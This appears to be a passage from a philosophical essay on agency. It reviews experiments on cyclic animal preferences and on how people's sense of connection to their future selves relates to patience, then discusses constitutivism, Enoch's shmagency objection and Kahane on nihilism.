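The roundworm *C. elegans* can have truly cyclic preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports experiments in which worms chose between pairs of attractive smells. At certain doses, they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers checked that the cycle did not come from mixing worms with different rankings, which can produce a cycle in the group even if no single worm has one. They traced it to single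 sensory neurons, in which one smell alters the response to another. Each worm can still pick a smell and crawl to it. But the researchers had to search for doses that produced a full cycle, so cycles may be rare in the soil.

Experiments on birds show how easily an animal can seem to lack a stable ranking. Unlike people, who can read instructions, birds have to learn what each option offers by trying it many times, and what they eat while learning affects how hungry they are. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that adding a poor third option changed which of two others starlings preferred. The effect depended on differences in the birds' state, so the starlings might have had one steady ranking when hungry and another when not. In an experiment by Bateson (2002), starlings' choices between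 three food sources showed no overall violation of transitivity, though adding the third source strengthened their preference for the best one. Gray jays seem to be less consistent. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to data on 12 jays, four failed it significantly.

Even when an animal's choices form a real cycle, it may be choosing well. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) presents a mathematical model of an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate and still violates transitivity. This can happen because the foods available now indicate what the animal will find next. A bird might do well to take a quick snack if a better food is likely to reappear soon, and to settle for a slow meal if it is not. Its choices between foods can then form a cycle, although they all serve one transitive preference for more food over less.

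## Experiments and surveys on concern for the future self

The experiments on ranking mostly asked people to choose between things they could have at the same time. Other experiments ask people to choose between money now and more money later, and compare their choices with how connected they feel to their future selves. Parfit thought that someone can rationally care less about a later self to whom she is only weakly connected. Psychologists have drawn on this view to predict that people who feel less connected to their future selves will be less willing to wait for the larger sum. This prediction could be right even if Parfit's view is wrong, and vice versa, because it is about what people do rather than what is reasonable.

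### Measuring connection and patience

In *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues (2009) measured connection with seven pictures of two circles, one for the present self and one for the self in ten years. In the first picture the circles do not overlap, and in the last they overlap almost completely. Participants chose one picture to show how similar they felt to their future self and one to show how connected they felt. They also rated how much they cared about and liked that self.

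Other researchers use numerical ratings. In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (2010), Bartels and Rips told students to think of their personality, beliefs, values, ambitions and so on, and then to rate their connection to the person they expected to become, from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same").

These questions mostly measure similarity, and people can expect to change without expecting to become someone else. A shy student who is working to become confident may give a low rating and still think of her confident future self as herself, much as Korsgaard's coward remains the same agent if he chooses to become brave. In a review chapter, Urminsky and Bartels cite research in which the number of shared features was not always the best predictor of whether people judged someone to be the same person.

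Measuring patience is even harder. In *Time Discounting* (2002), Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue describe the two most common methods. In a choice task, such as the one the amnesic patient KC completed, someone who takes $100 today over $120 in a year has a discount rate of at least 20 per cent a year, because at 20 per cent, $120 in a year is worth $120/1.2 = $100 today. In a matching task, she names the amount in a year that she would value as much as $100 today, so a single answer gives an exact rate.

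Small changes in the question can greatly change people's answers. When Shane Frederick and Daniel Read asked people what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, so a future dollar was worth a hundredth of a present one. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, so a future dollar was worth half a present one.

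People also have reasons to take money early that are unrelated to how they regard their future selves. They may expect prices to rise, or doubt that the researchers will pay. In one experiment, 82 per cent of participants preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When another group was offered a 50 per cent chance of receiving either sum they chose, only 39 per cent preferred the earlier one. Much of the appeal of immediate money may therefore be its certainty. Frederick and colleagues suspect that if researchers removed all such influences, many choices would show little or no preference for the present as such.

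### Whether people who feel connected are more patient

Shane Frederick was the first to test the prediction. In his 1999 dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, he discussed the view that the stages of one person's life are as separate as different people, and tried to estimate how much discounting this view might justify. According to Bartels and Rips, who describe the study as he published it in 2003, participants rated how similar they were to themselves at several points in the past and future, such as 10 or 20 years away. They also said how much money at each of these times would be as good as $100 tomorrow. The correlations between similarity and patience were negligible.

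Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues found a clearer relationship in three studies. In the first, 164 Stanford undergraduates answered the questions about their future selves. In a second session, 93 students answered the same questions and made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one in 10 to 75 days. Sixty-five students attended both sessions, which were at least a week apart. The researchers measured patience by how often a student chose the later sum.

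The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with patience. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.

| Question about the self in ten years | Asked at least a week before the choices (65 students) | Asked in the same session (93 students) |
|---|---|---|
| How similar do you feel? | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| How connected do you feel? | 0.30 | 0.07 |
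| How much do you care? | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| How much do you like that self? | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Similarity was the best predictor, though a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in patience. The question about caring comes closest to measuring concern for one's future self, but answers to it predicted patience only weakly. They were also only weakly correlated with similarity (0.14 among the 164 students). A student could apparently expect to be very different in ten years and still care a lot about her future self. So the relationship between similarity and patience may not depend on concern at all.

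In the second study, 40 people made choices for real money, and each received 18 per cent of one sum they had chosen. Similarity correlated with patience at 0.30, which in so small a group is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Participants also said which of 96 words, such as names of character traits, described them now and which would describe them in ten years. Those who chose circles showing more similarity gave the same answer for both selves more often, which suggests that the circles reflect how people expect to change.

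The third study was about wealth. The researchers recruited 155 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, aged 20 to 86, and analysed the answers of the 149 who reported their finances. Similarity had a correlation of 0.34 with assets, which fell to 0.23 after controlling for age, and almost no correlation with debts.

Feeling similar to one's future self might lead a person to save, but Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues point out that the influence could run the other way. Someone who expects to be well off in ten years may find it pleasant to identify with their future self. Income could also affect both, because people who earn more can save more and may expect their lives to stay much as they are. The paper's analyses account for age and education but not income.

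These results are hard to reconcile with Frederick's. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues suggest that pictures may let people report their connection more concretely than numbers do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Bartels and Rips found a relationship using numerical ratings modelled on Frederick's. In their first study, 39 students rated their connection to themselves at six points from 1 to 40 years ahead and answered 17 matching questions about money. In this study and a second one, the stronger a participant's connection between two points in life, the less she discounted benefits, including money and good days at work, over that interval.

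The results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Frederick compared different people at the same distance in time, and one person's rating of 70 may mean the same as another's 50. Comparing different periods of one person's life avoids this problem, but people might expect to change most in the next few years and also discount money most steeply over those years, without one causing the other.

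Bartels and Rips therefore ran three further studies to separate the effect of personal change from the effect of time. Participants read about fictional characters who would go through a life-changing event, such as a religious conversion, at different points in the future. They then decided when each character should receive benefits or bear costs. They tended to put benefits before the event and costs after it.

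Participants moved the benefits earlier and left the costs for later, so they seem to have favoured the earlier self at the later one's expense. They may have thought a convert would no longer enjoy what he used to like, but this explains the timing of the benefits more easily than that of the costs. They were also choosing for a character in a story, and people might be less willing to burden their own later selves.

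### Changing how connected people feel

In other experiments, reported in *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), Bartels and Urminsky tried to change people's sense of connection to their future selves by telling some of them that a person's identity is unstable. People who felt less continuity, whether because of the experiment or because they already felt that way, were more willing to accept a smaller sum sooner. They also waited less time to save money on a purchase and demanded more compensation for receiving a gift card late.

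Wealth cannot explain why changing what people were told affected their choices. Another explanation is that people who expect to change also expect to want different things. If a woman thinks she will soon lose interest in clothes, she has a reason to use a clothes shop's gift card now, however much she cares about her future self. But this explanation works less well for money, which she could later spend on whatever she wanted.

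In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hal Hershfield, who also led the study with the circles, and his colleagues tried to strengthen people's connection to their future selves. They had participants interact with realistic computer images of themselves as older people, using virtual reality or interactive decision aids. In all four studies, these participants were more willing to accept money later. The images may have made them feel closer to their future selves, but they may just have made old age easier to imagine.

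Christensen and Hershfield (2024) write that strengthening people's connection to their future selves improves their decisions by leading them to set aside more for those selves. The experiments support this for choices that people make during a study. But saving for retirement takes hundreds of choices over decades, and a person who sees a picture of her aged face once may not be thinking of it when she is paid five years later. The evidence about long-term saving from the Bay Area study is correlational, so it can't show that a stronger connection would make people save more.

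### The future self and a stranger

Neither KC's patience nor that of the people in these experiments shows whether they have special regard for their future selves. A better test compares how people treat their future selves with how they treat others.

Bartels and Rips describe an experiment by Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy (2008) in which students decided how much of an unpleasant liquid someone should drink for the sake of science. One group chose an amount to drink themselves that day, another chose an amount to drink themselves next semester, and a third chose an amount for the next participant. The students chose similar amounts for their future selves and for the next participant, and less for themselves that day.

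The students apparently cared no more about sparing themselves this small discomfort next semester than about sparing a stranger. They might well have favored themselves if the drink had been dangerous. They were presumably also studying for degrees that would take several more semesters. If so, a person can pursue a long project while treating her future self in some respects like anyone else. This fits the idea that a project requires only a narrow concern for whoever will continue it.

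### Tibetan monastics who deny a lasting self

Buddhist philosophers teach that no self lasts through a person's life, and that people who understand this will fear death less and be more generous. Parfit thought that accepting his own view of personal identity could have similar effects. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested the idea by surveying monks and nuns at Tibetan monasteries in India, along with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus in India, and Americans who were mostly Christian or non-religious.

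The researchers first checked whether members of each group believed what their tradition teaches. They asked 520 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years. The monastics averaged 6, and all of them answered 0 for five years. The monastics also strongly rejected the idea of a core self that stays the same through life, and 95 per cent said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death.

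The researchers then measured fear of death with a questionnaire that includes four statements about the loss of the self, such as that dying in a year is frightening because of "the loss and destruction of the self". In another task, participants imagined that they would die in six months unless they took a medicine that would give them six more months. They could instead let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, as the time the stranger would gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

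Someone who valued the stranger's time as much as her own would keep the medicine if the stranger would gain three months and give it up if the stranger would gain a year. The last column of the table shows how many people kept it every time.

| Group | Connection to future self (0 to 100) | Fear of losing the self (1 to 7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 5.7 | 72% |
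| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.0 | Not tested |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52 | 3.6 | Not tested |
| Hindus in India | 57 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 3.1 | 26% |
| Non-religious Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 3.3 | 31% |

The monastics feared losing the self more than any other group did, and were the least willing to give up the medicine. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They had also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer, and the scholars gave an average of 2.2 for fear of losing the self. The monastics' overall fear of death, though, was similar to that of most other groups.

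Nichols and colleagues found that the monastics believed in life after death no less than the other groups, so a lack of such belief cannot explain their fear. Their choices about the medicine may have other explanations. The monastics may have answered more honestly than the other groups, or they may have thought they could do more good with six months than a random stranger could with five years. In the second case, their regard for themselves might derive from their work, as on Perry's account. The survey covered only one Buddhist tradition and no long-term meditators, and the choices about the medicine were hypothetical.

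Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics still feel that they persist through life, whatever they believe. When someone remembers a childhood event or imagines next year, it seems to her that she is the one in the scene, and philosophical argument may not remove this impression. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self learned from doctrine, which reflection can remove, and an innate attachment that only prolonged meditation can remove. On this explanation, the monastics might fear death more than Christians do because they still feel attached to a self but don't expect it to survive death.

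The role of memory and imagination in this explanation is uncertain, because KC could not remember or imagine events in this way and still valued his future. But his choices about money do not show whether he would have kept the medicine.

Most of the monastics showed a great deal of special regard for their future selves, so they are not a counterexample to the future-self claim. They do count against a more demanding version, on which a person must believe she is connected to her future self. They were pursuing training that takes years, although they said that nothing of their present character would remain in five years.

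### Impatience and long projects

A person who saves little may still carry out projects that take years. Frederick and colleagues discuss a study by John Warner and Saul Pleeter of more than 60,000 members of the US armed forces who were offered either a single payment or an annual one during a reduction in staff. A mid-ranking serviceman with nine years' service, for example, could choose between $22,283 at once and $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The interest rate was 7 per cent, but people generally had to discount the future by at least 17.5 per cent a year for the single payment to be better by their own standards. More than half the officers and over 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the single payment.

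Some of them may have needed the money to start a new life or pay off debts. Even if they were simply impatient, many had already spent years in a career. The choice measured how they valued money over eighteen years and gave little evidence of whether they could stick to a course of action.

Patience about money also predicts other behaviour less well than one might expect. Victor Fuchs found that people's choices between sums such as $1,500 now and $4,000 in five years did not correlate with whether they smoked, wore seat belts or exercised. Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) proposed a separate measure of the tendency to make plans and keep to them. In preliminary results, this tendency was the best predictor of whether people exercised, flossed and paid bills on time, while ordinary measures of discounting best predicted whether they saved money or had credit-card debts.

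Finishing a long project probably depends more on keeping to plans than on being willing to wait for money. A novelist may spend every advance as soon as it arrives and still write each morning because she has decided to finish the book. Most of the experiments with circles and aged faces measure whether people would save money or spend it, so they are mainly evidence about how well people provide for their future. They provide hardly any evidence about whether someone with no special regard for her future self could finish a book.

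## What follows if a claim fails

Even if an attitude is not part of what it is to be an agent, a being that has it might still be harmed by losing it. A novelist who finished a book without any special regard for her future self would show that long projects do not require such regard, but not that the rest of us could safely lose ours. Similarly, some possible agent might act without wanting anything, although KD, who became apathetic after his strokes, did very little until he was treated.

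Even if a claim about what agency requires is true, it does not tell us what happens to a being that fails to meet the requirement. If every agent must have a pro-attitude, for example, someone who lost all of hers would no longer be an agent, but she might lie still, wander about or go on pouring tea out of habit.

### If a judgement can move someone by itself

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith discussed three claims that are hard to hold together: that morality is objective, that moral judgements are necessarily connected with motivation, and that Hume was right that motivation requires desire. If morality is objective, a moral judgement seems to be a belief about a fact. But if beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, two people could share the belief while only one is motivated by it.

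If the attitude claim is false because a judgement can move someone by itself, Hume was wrong and the conflict disappears. The man who visits his tedious uncle because he thinks he ought to would not need to be fond of the uncle or have a general wish to do what is right. He also could not excuse himself from visiting by saying that he had no desire that could have moved him.

Even if the attitude claim is true, morality might not depend on the desires people already have. Smith thinks a judgement can create a new desire. If so, the visitor acts on a desire he did not have before he made the judgement. Morality would depend on existing desires only if Sinhababu is right that reasoning must start from a desire in order to change our desires. That thesis therefore matters more to morality than the attitude claim does. Neither bears on whether the visitor's judgement is true.

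### If agents need not rank everything

An agent whose preferences have gaps has no ordinary utility function. An adviser could no longer assume that careful questioning would always reveal a best option. She could tell the job chooser not to take A when A-plus is available, but she might be unable to recommend either A-plus or B over the other. Two people with the same values and the same information could take different jobs without either making a mistake.

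Reason leaves some choices open only if the ranking claim fails as a theory of agency and Gustafsson's argument that gaps in preferences are irrational fails too. He could agree that people with such gaps are agents and still consider the gaps irrational.

A being that ranked no options at all would be much worse off than the job chooser. It would not even prefer tea to scalding water. It could still act on whichever desire came to mind, but it would avoid harm only by luck unless its desires differed in strength, as the cat's apparently do.

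### If projects need neither lasting preferences nor self-concern

If the lasting-preference claim is false, a person who wants to finish a terrace may do better to practise sticking to her decisions than to try to stay enthusiastic. Someone with neither lasting preferences nor plans would have to decide every morning to continue, like the forgetful writer.

If the future-self claim is false, a woman of thirty who smokes heavily and spends all her savings, knowing what this will mean at seventy, need not have failed as an agent. We can still call her imprudent, but we need another ground for doing so. Smith argues that Humeans struggle to provide one. On the Humean view he considers, we can criticise what someone wants for its own sake only if her desires are not suitably general or do not form a coherent and unified set. The smoker's desires could be suitably general, coherent and unified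 without including any concern for her later self. A Humean could point out that her illness will frustrate something else she wants, such as seeing her novel in print, but could not criticise her if she wanted nothing of the kind.

### Norms built into agency

Constitutivists try to answer someone like the smoker by showing that she is already committed to the standards she ignores. Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, describes their view roughly as holding that constitutive features of agency, actual or ideal, explain why reasons, values and moral norms have force for us. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011), the view's best-known critic, credits its recent popularity mostly to Korsgaard and Velleman.

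Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains Korsgaard's version by comparing actions with houses. Providing shelter is part of what makes something a house, so someone who builds a house that lets in the rain has failed at what she was trying to do, and not just by other people's standards. Korsgaard thinks that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. This requires that your means work and that what you do comes from you, not merely from forces inside you. On her view, anyone who acts is trying to meet these standards, and meeting them fully involves being moral.

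In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) divides the constitutivist's work into two tasks. The first is to derive norms of rationality and morality from the nature of agency, and the second is to show that agency is not optional in the way that chess is. Constitutivists use claims about desire, choice and time as premises for the derivation, but they need them in different strengths.

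Korsgaard's argument about choice, like the ranking claim, begins with a conflict between desires. She holds, as in her reply to Parfit, that you have to settle the conflict by identifying with a principle of choice, which also applies to similar cases. Someone who identified only with each desire as it came would be, in her words, "a mere heap" of impulses.

This argument requires the agent to be guided by something general, but it does not require complete preferences. Simon's tenant, who takes the first flat that meets her requirements, has a principle of choice without a ranking of flats. Garnett doubts that every agent is guided by something general. He discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. She cannot bring herself to sign the papers, and sides with her desire to keep the child. She need not think that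 other mothers should do the same, or that she would do it again with another child. Korsgaard might reply that on further reflection the mother would see this desire as just another force inside her. Garnett answers that people can step back from their principles in the same way.

Korsgaard also has to explain how anyone can act badly. She says that a bad action is still an action, but a defective one, just as a leaky house is still a house because shelter comes in degrees. Garnett objects that her argument about conflict does not seem to allow for degrees, since a person either identifies with a principle or does not. Korsgaard answers that some principles unify an agent better than others. A woman with circular preferences might then be a less unified agent than one with a clear ranking. But this requires a further argument that agents must aim at unity, which Garnett finds only implicit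 in Korsgaard's book.

Her argument for morality needs a stronger version of the attitude claim. Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, reconstructs it in this way:

1. Agents must regard the ends they freely choose as good.
2. They cannot regard this goodness as something that the ends already had, so they must take their own choice to have conferred it.
3. If they take their own choices to confer goodness, they must take other people's choices to do so too.

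Fyfe, who defends Korsgaard, considers the step from valuing your own choices to valuing other people's the most problematic. Without it, he thinks, we would have something like Sartre's existentialism, on which you must value your own free choices but need not value anyone else's. In Fyfe's example, a well-off man pretends to be a firefighter to get a free haircut from a barber who is nearly bankrupt. On the existentialist view, he could value his own choices while ignoring the barber's.

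The starting point, that agents see their ends as good, is also open to doubt. It does not follow from the weak claim that agents have some disposition to pursue their ends. Quinn's man could climb on a chair to turn on a radio without seeing anything good in its being on. So if Korsgaard relies on this premise, she needs the strongest version of the attitude claim, which is also the easiest to dispute.

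Velleman does not require agents to approve of what they do, but he needs them all to share the aim of understanding themselves. If each agent merely favoured something or other, their agency would give them no common standard. He does not need a complete ranking. Ferrero explains that on Velleman's view people can make sense of what they do through a story about their lives, a psychological explanation, or a combination of the two. The nature of agency does not determine which, and the choice may be arbitrary. Ferrero agrees that a constitutivist can accept arbitrary choices, and adds that the nature of agency may also leave open how far a single agent extends in time.

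Smith turned to the nature of agency because his earlier defence of morality had failed. In 1994 he had argued that all fully rational people would converge on the same basic desires. He now illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's arguments carefully, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Contractualists base morality on principles that people could agree to. To say which of the two started from the wrong premises, we would already need to know what is really desirable.

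Smith therefore starts from what agents are, and ranks them by how well they satisfy their desires. The lowest-ranked agents need only desires and beliefs, so he counts infants, kangaroos, sharks and perhaps some insects as agents. Ideal agents must want the means to their ends in proportion to how much they want the ends and how confident they are that the means will work. This requires desires whose strengths we can compare, which comes close to requiring a complete ranking. Ideal agents must also want not to interfere with their later selves or with anyone else.

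Smith ascribes these features only to ideal agents, so a person with gaps in her preferences or no concern for her future is not a counterexample. But he then has to explain why someone far from the ideal should be guided by what an ideal agent would want.

### Agents and shmagents

Enoch raised this kind of question against all constitutivists in his 2006 article "Agency, Shmagency". He imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim is constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it cannot act without trying to constitute itself as an agent, it can answer, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like" (quoted in Ferrero), and be perfectly happy to perform "shmactions", which are like actions but lack the constitutive aim.

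Enoch's argument relies on a comparison between agency and games. The rules of chess specify how a rook moves, but they give you no reason to play chess. Likewise, even if concern for your future self were one of the rules of agency, you could ask why you should be an agent rather than a shmagent, which is like an agent but lacks that concern. The constitutivist would have to find a reason outside the rules of agency.

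Ferrero replies that agency differs from games in two ways. First, playing any game, or deciding to stop, is an exercise of agency, but many actions are not moves in chess. Second, a person can stop playing chess while she considers whether to play, but considering whether to be an agent requires being one. Asking for a reason to act and being ready to respond to it are exercises of agency, so a being that was indifferent to reasons could say the words but could not ask the question sincerely.

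People can still stop being agents, by falling asleep or dying. Someone who decides to end her life responds to what she takes to be a reason until she loses consciousness. Ferrero argues that nobody can demand a reason to become an agent without already being one.

Enoch suggests that a person who cannot leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly. Ferrero answers that this makes sense for chess, where someone forced to play at gunpoint may only pretend to try to win. But people pretend intentionally, so a person who pretended to be an agent would be one. Smith argues that anyone who wonders what she can know by reflection is already acting, because she is attending to a question in order to satisfy her curiosity.

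Enoch also objects that this reply shows only that nobody can be a shmagent and argue about it, not that the shmagent would be wrong. Ferrero accepts that constitutivists may be unable to refute every sceptic, but thinks they don't need to.

Some philosophers doubt that constitutivists need to rely on inescapability. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have mistaken where agency's constitutive norm gets its authority, and so have overestimated Enoch's objection. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. Similarly, a parent has reason to feed her child even if she had no reason to become a parent. But Enoch could answer that the parent's reason comes from the child's hunger, not from what it is to be a parent.

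Even if Ferrero's reply succeeds, it covers only what a person needs to ask why she should be an agent. He argues from a very general idea of agency as the capacity to respond to reasons, ask for them and give them. He admits that this idea may be too thin to derive particular norms from. Someone who professes indifference to self-constitution may just be proposing a different account of agency.

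We can therefore test how far the reply extends by asking whether someone could raise a doubt about an attitude she lacks. A person who asks why she should pursue anything is already pursuing an answer, so she has a pro-attitude in the weakest sense. The job chooser, however, can ask why she should rank A against B and consider every reply without ranking the two. The woman who smokes can ask why she should care about herself at seventy. She has to stay interested for the few minutes it takes to hear the answer, but she doesn't have to care about her life forty years from now. Even Parfit's young Russian could discuss the question with his wife while arranging to frustrate his later self.

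So the reply works for bare action, and perhaps for a little consistency while the conversation lasts, but not for complete rankings or prudence. Korsgaard could try to extend it by arguing that most of what we choose takes time. But her argument would then depend on her premises about plans of life, and someone could reject those premises without ceasing to be an agent. Leffler, too, argues that new forms of Enoch's objection apply to the leading constitutivist theories of morality. He defends a Humean constitutivism that bases reasons on the desires of ideal agents, and argues that these desires give everyone reason to cooperate with other cooperative people.

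### Someone who believes that nothing matters

A person cannot stop being an agent while she asks about agency, so she might have to judge it by its own standards and find that it fails. Ferrero describes the paradox she would face if she discovered a conclusive reason not to be an agent. In taking any step to comply, she would be responding to a reason, and so exercising the agency she was supposed to give up. A nihilist avoids this paradox because she thinks there are no reasons for or against anything. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, asks what would happen to someone who really believed this.

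Kahane takes nihilism to be the view that nothing is good or bad and that nobody has any reason to do, want or feel anything. He begins with a young Swiss man who, while staying with the philosopher R. M. Hare, read Camus and despaired because he thought nothing mattered. Hare told him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and that he was plainly concerned about many things. Kahane replies that Hare may be wrong about what "matters" means. If things matter only when they matter objectively, and nothing does, the guest was right that nothing matters. But his despair was still confused, because in that case it would not be bad that nothing matters.

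Kahane thinks it very unlikely that a nihilist would go on much as before, though many philosophers have concluded that she would. First, someone who comes to believe that nothing matters will stop believing that justice or her career matters, just as someone who comes to believe that there are no witches stops believing that her neighbour is one. Second, what people care about tends to follow what they think is worth caring about. A keen birdwatcher who decides that birdwatching is utterly pointless will probably lose interest in it. Kahane infers that a nihilist would probably stop caring about many or most of the things she had valued.

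Kahane does not assume that beliefs can produce desires by themselves. A Humean could suppose that people have a standing desire for whatever is valuable, and this desire would have no effect once they believed that nothing was valuable. He thinks that anyone who expects a nihilist to go on as before must deny that beliefs about value make any difference to what people care about.

That conclusion is too strong. Someone may take up birdwatching because she thinks it worthwhile and come to love it so much that she would continue without the belief. A birdwatcher who does quit usually has something else she considers better to do. A nihilist does not, because gardening seems to her just as pointless as birdwatching. People who lose faith in one activity may therefore be a poor guide to how someone would act after losing faith in all of them at once.

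The influence may also run from feelings to beliefs. In *Endorsing desires is the answer to nihilism*, Silk interprets Nietzsche as holding that nihilistic beliefs come from nihilistic feelings and bodily states. Some people who call birdwatching pointless may have lost interest in it first. Kahane says he is concerned only with people who are depressed because they think nothing matters, not with those who think so because they are depressed.

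Even Kahane expects hunger, aversion to pain and cold, and the attraction of sensory pleasures to survive nihilism, because they do not depend on beliefs about value. Moral ideals, long-term prudence and personal projects probably would not. If Nora became a nihilist, she might still make tea because she was thirsty, but let her train leave because she no longer cared about the job it took her to. Kahane grants that she would still take effective means to her remaining ends. She would therefore still have pro-attitudes and act on them, and she might face fewer conflicts than before. Kahane compares such a change to personal death, but she would still be an agent.

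A convinced nihilist might stop acting altogether if people can desire only what seems good to them, as some philosophers hold. Kahane mentions patients with akinetic mutism, one of whom said after recovering that in that state "Nothing mattered". He does not claim that nihilists would end up like this. Brain damage rather than a belief caused the patients' condition, so their cases show only that a conscious person can be almost completely inactive. A convinced nihilist who still got up and made breakfast would be a counterexample to the view that people can desire only what seems good to them.

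Defenders of that view could reply that she did not really believe in nihilism. Kahane replies similarly to critics who point out that philosophers who deny the existence of values seem to live normally. He says that most of them deny only moral values, and that people can sincerely assert a theory without fully believing it. He adds that nihilists who stopped acting would be unlikely to report it in academic journals. These are fair points, but they make his prediction hard to test, because anyone who stays active may be said not to fully believe in nihilism.

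He also rejects the suggestion that a nihilist would go on deliberating because human beings cannot avoid it. Ferrero's argument shows that anyone who asks whether to be an agent is acting, but not that she must keep asking.

A separate question is whether it would be irrational for a nihilist to want anything. According to WashU's summary of Allan Hazlett's *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, nihilism seems to require total indifference because desire is a kind of evaluation. Gregory (2026) explains in a review that for Hazlett a desire is accurate only if its object is good, so if nothing were good, all our desires would seem irrational. Yet a nihilist also seems able to have some desires without fault. If Nora is thirsty, for example, it is hard to see what mistake she would make in wanting a drink. On Kahane's definition of nihilism, she would have no reason to want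 the drink and no reason to stop wanting it.

Kahane concludes that we should avoid believing in nihilism, using an argument like Pascal's wager. If nothing matters, we lose nothing by thinking that some things do. If some things do matter, a person who wrongly became a nihilist might stop caring about all of them. He thinks we even have reason not to investigate whether nihilism is true. This argument can persuade only people who are not yet nihilists, and its strength depends on how much they would stop caring about if they became nihilists. If they would still care about most things, wrongly believing in nihilism would do them much less harm.
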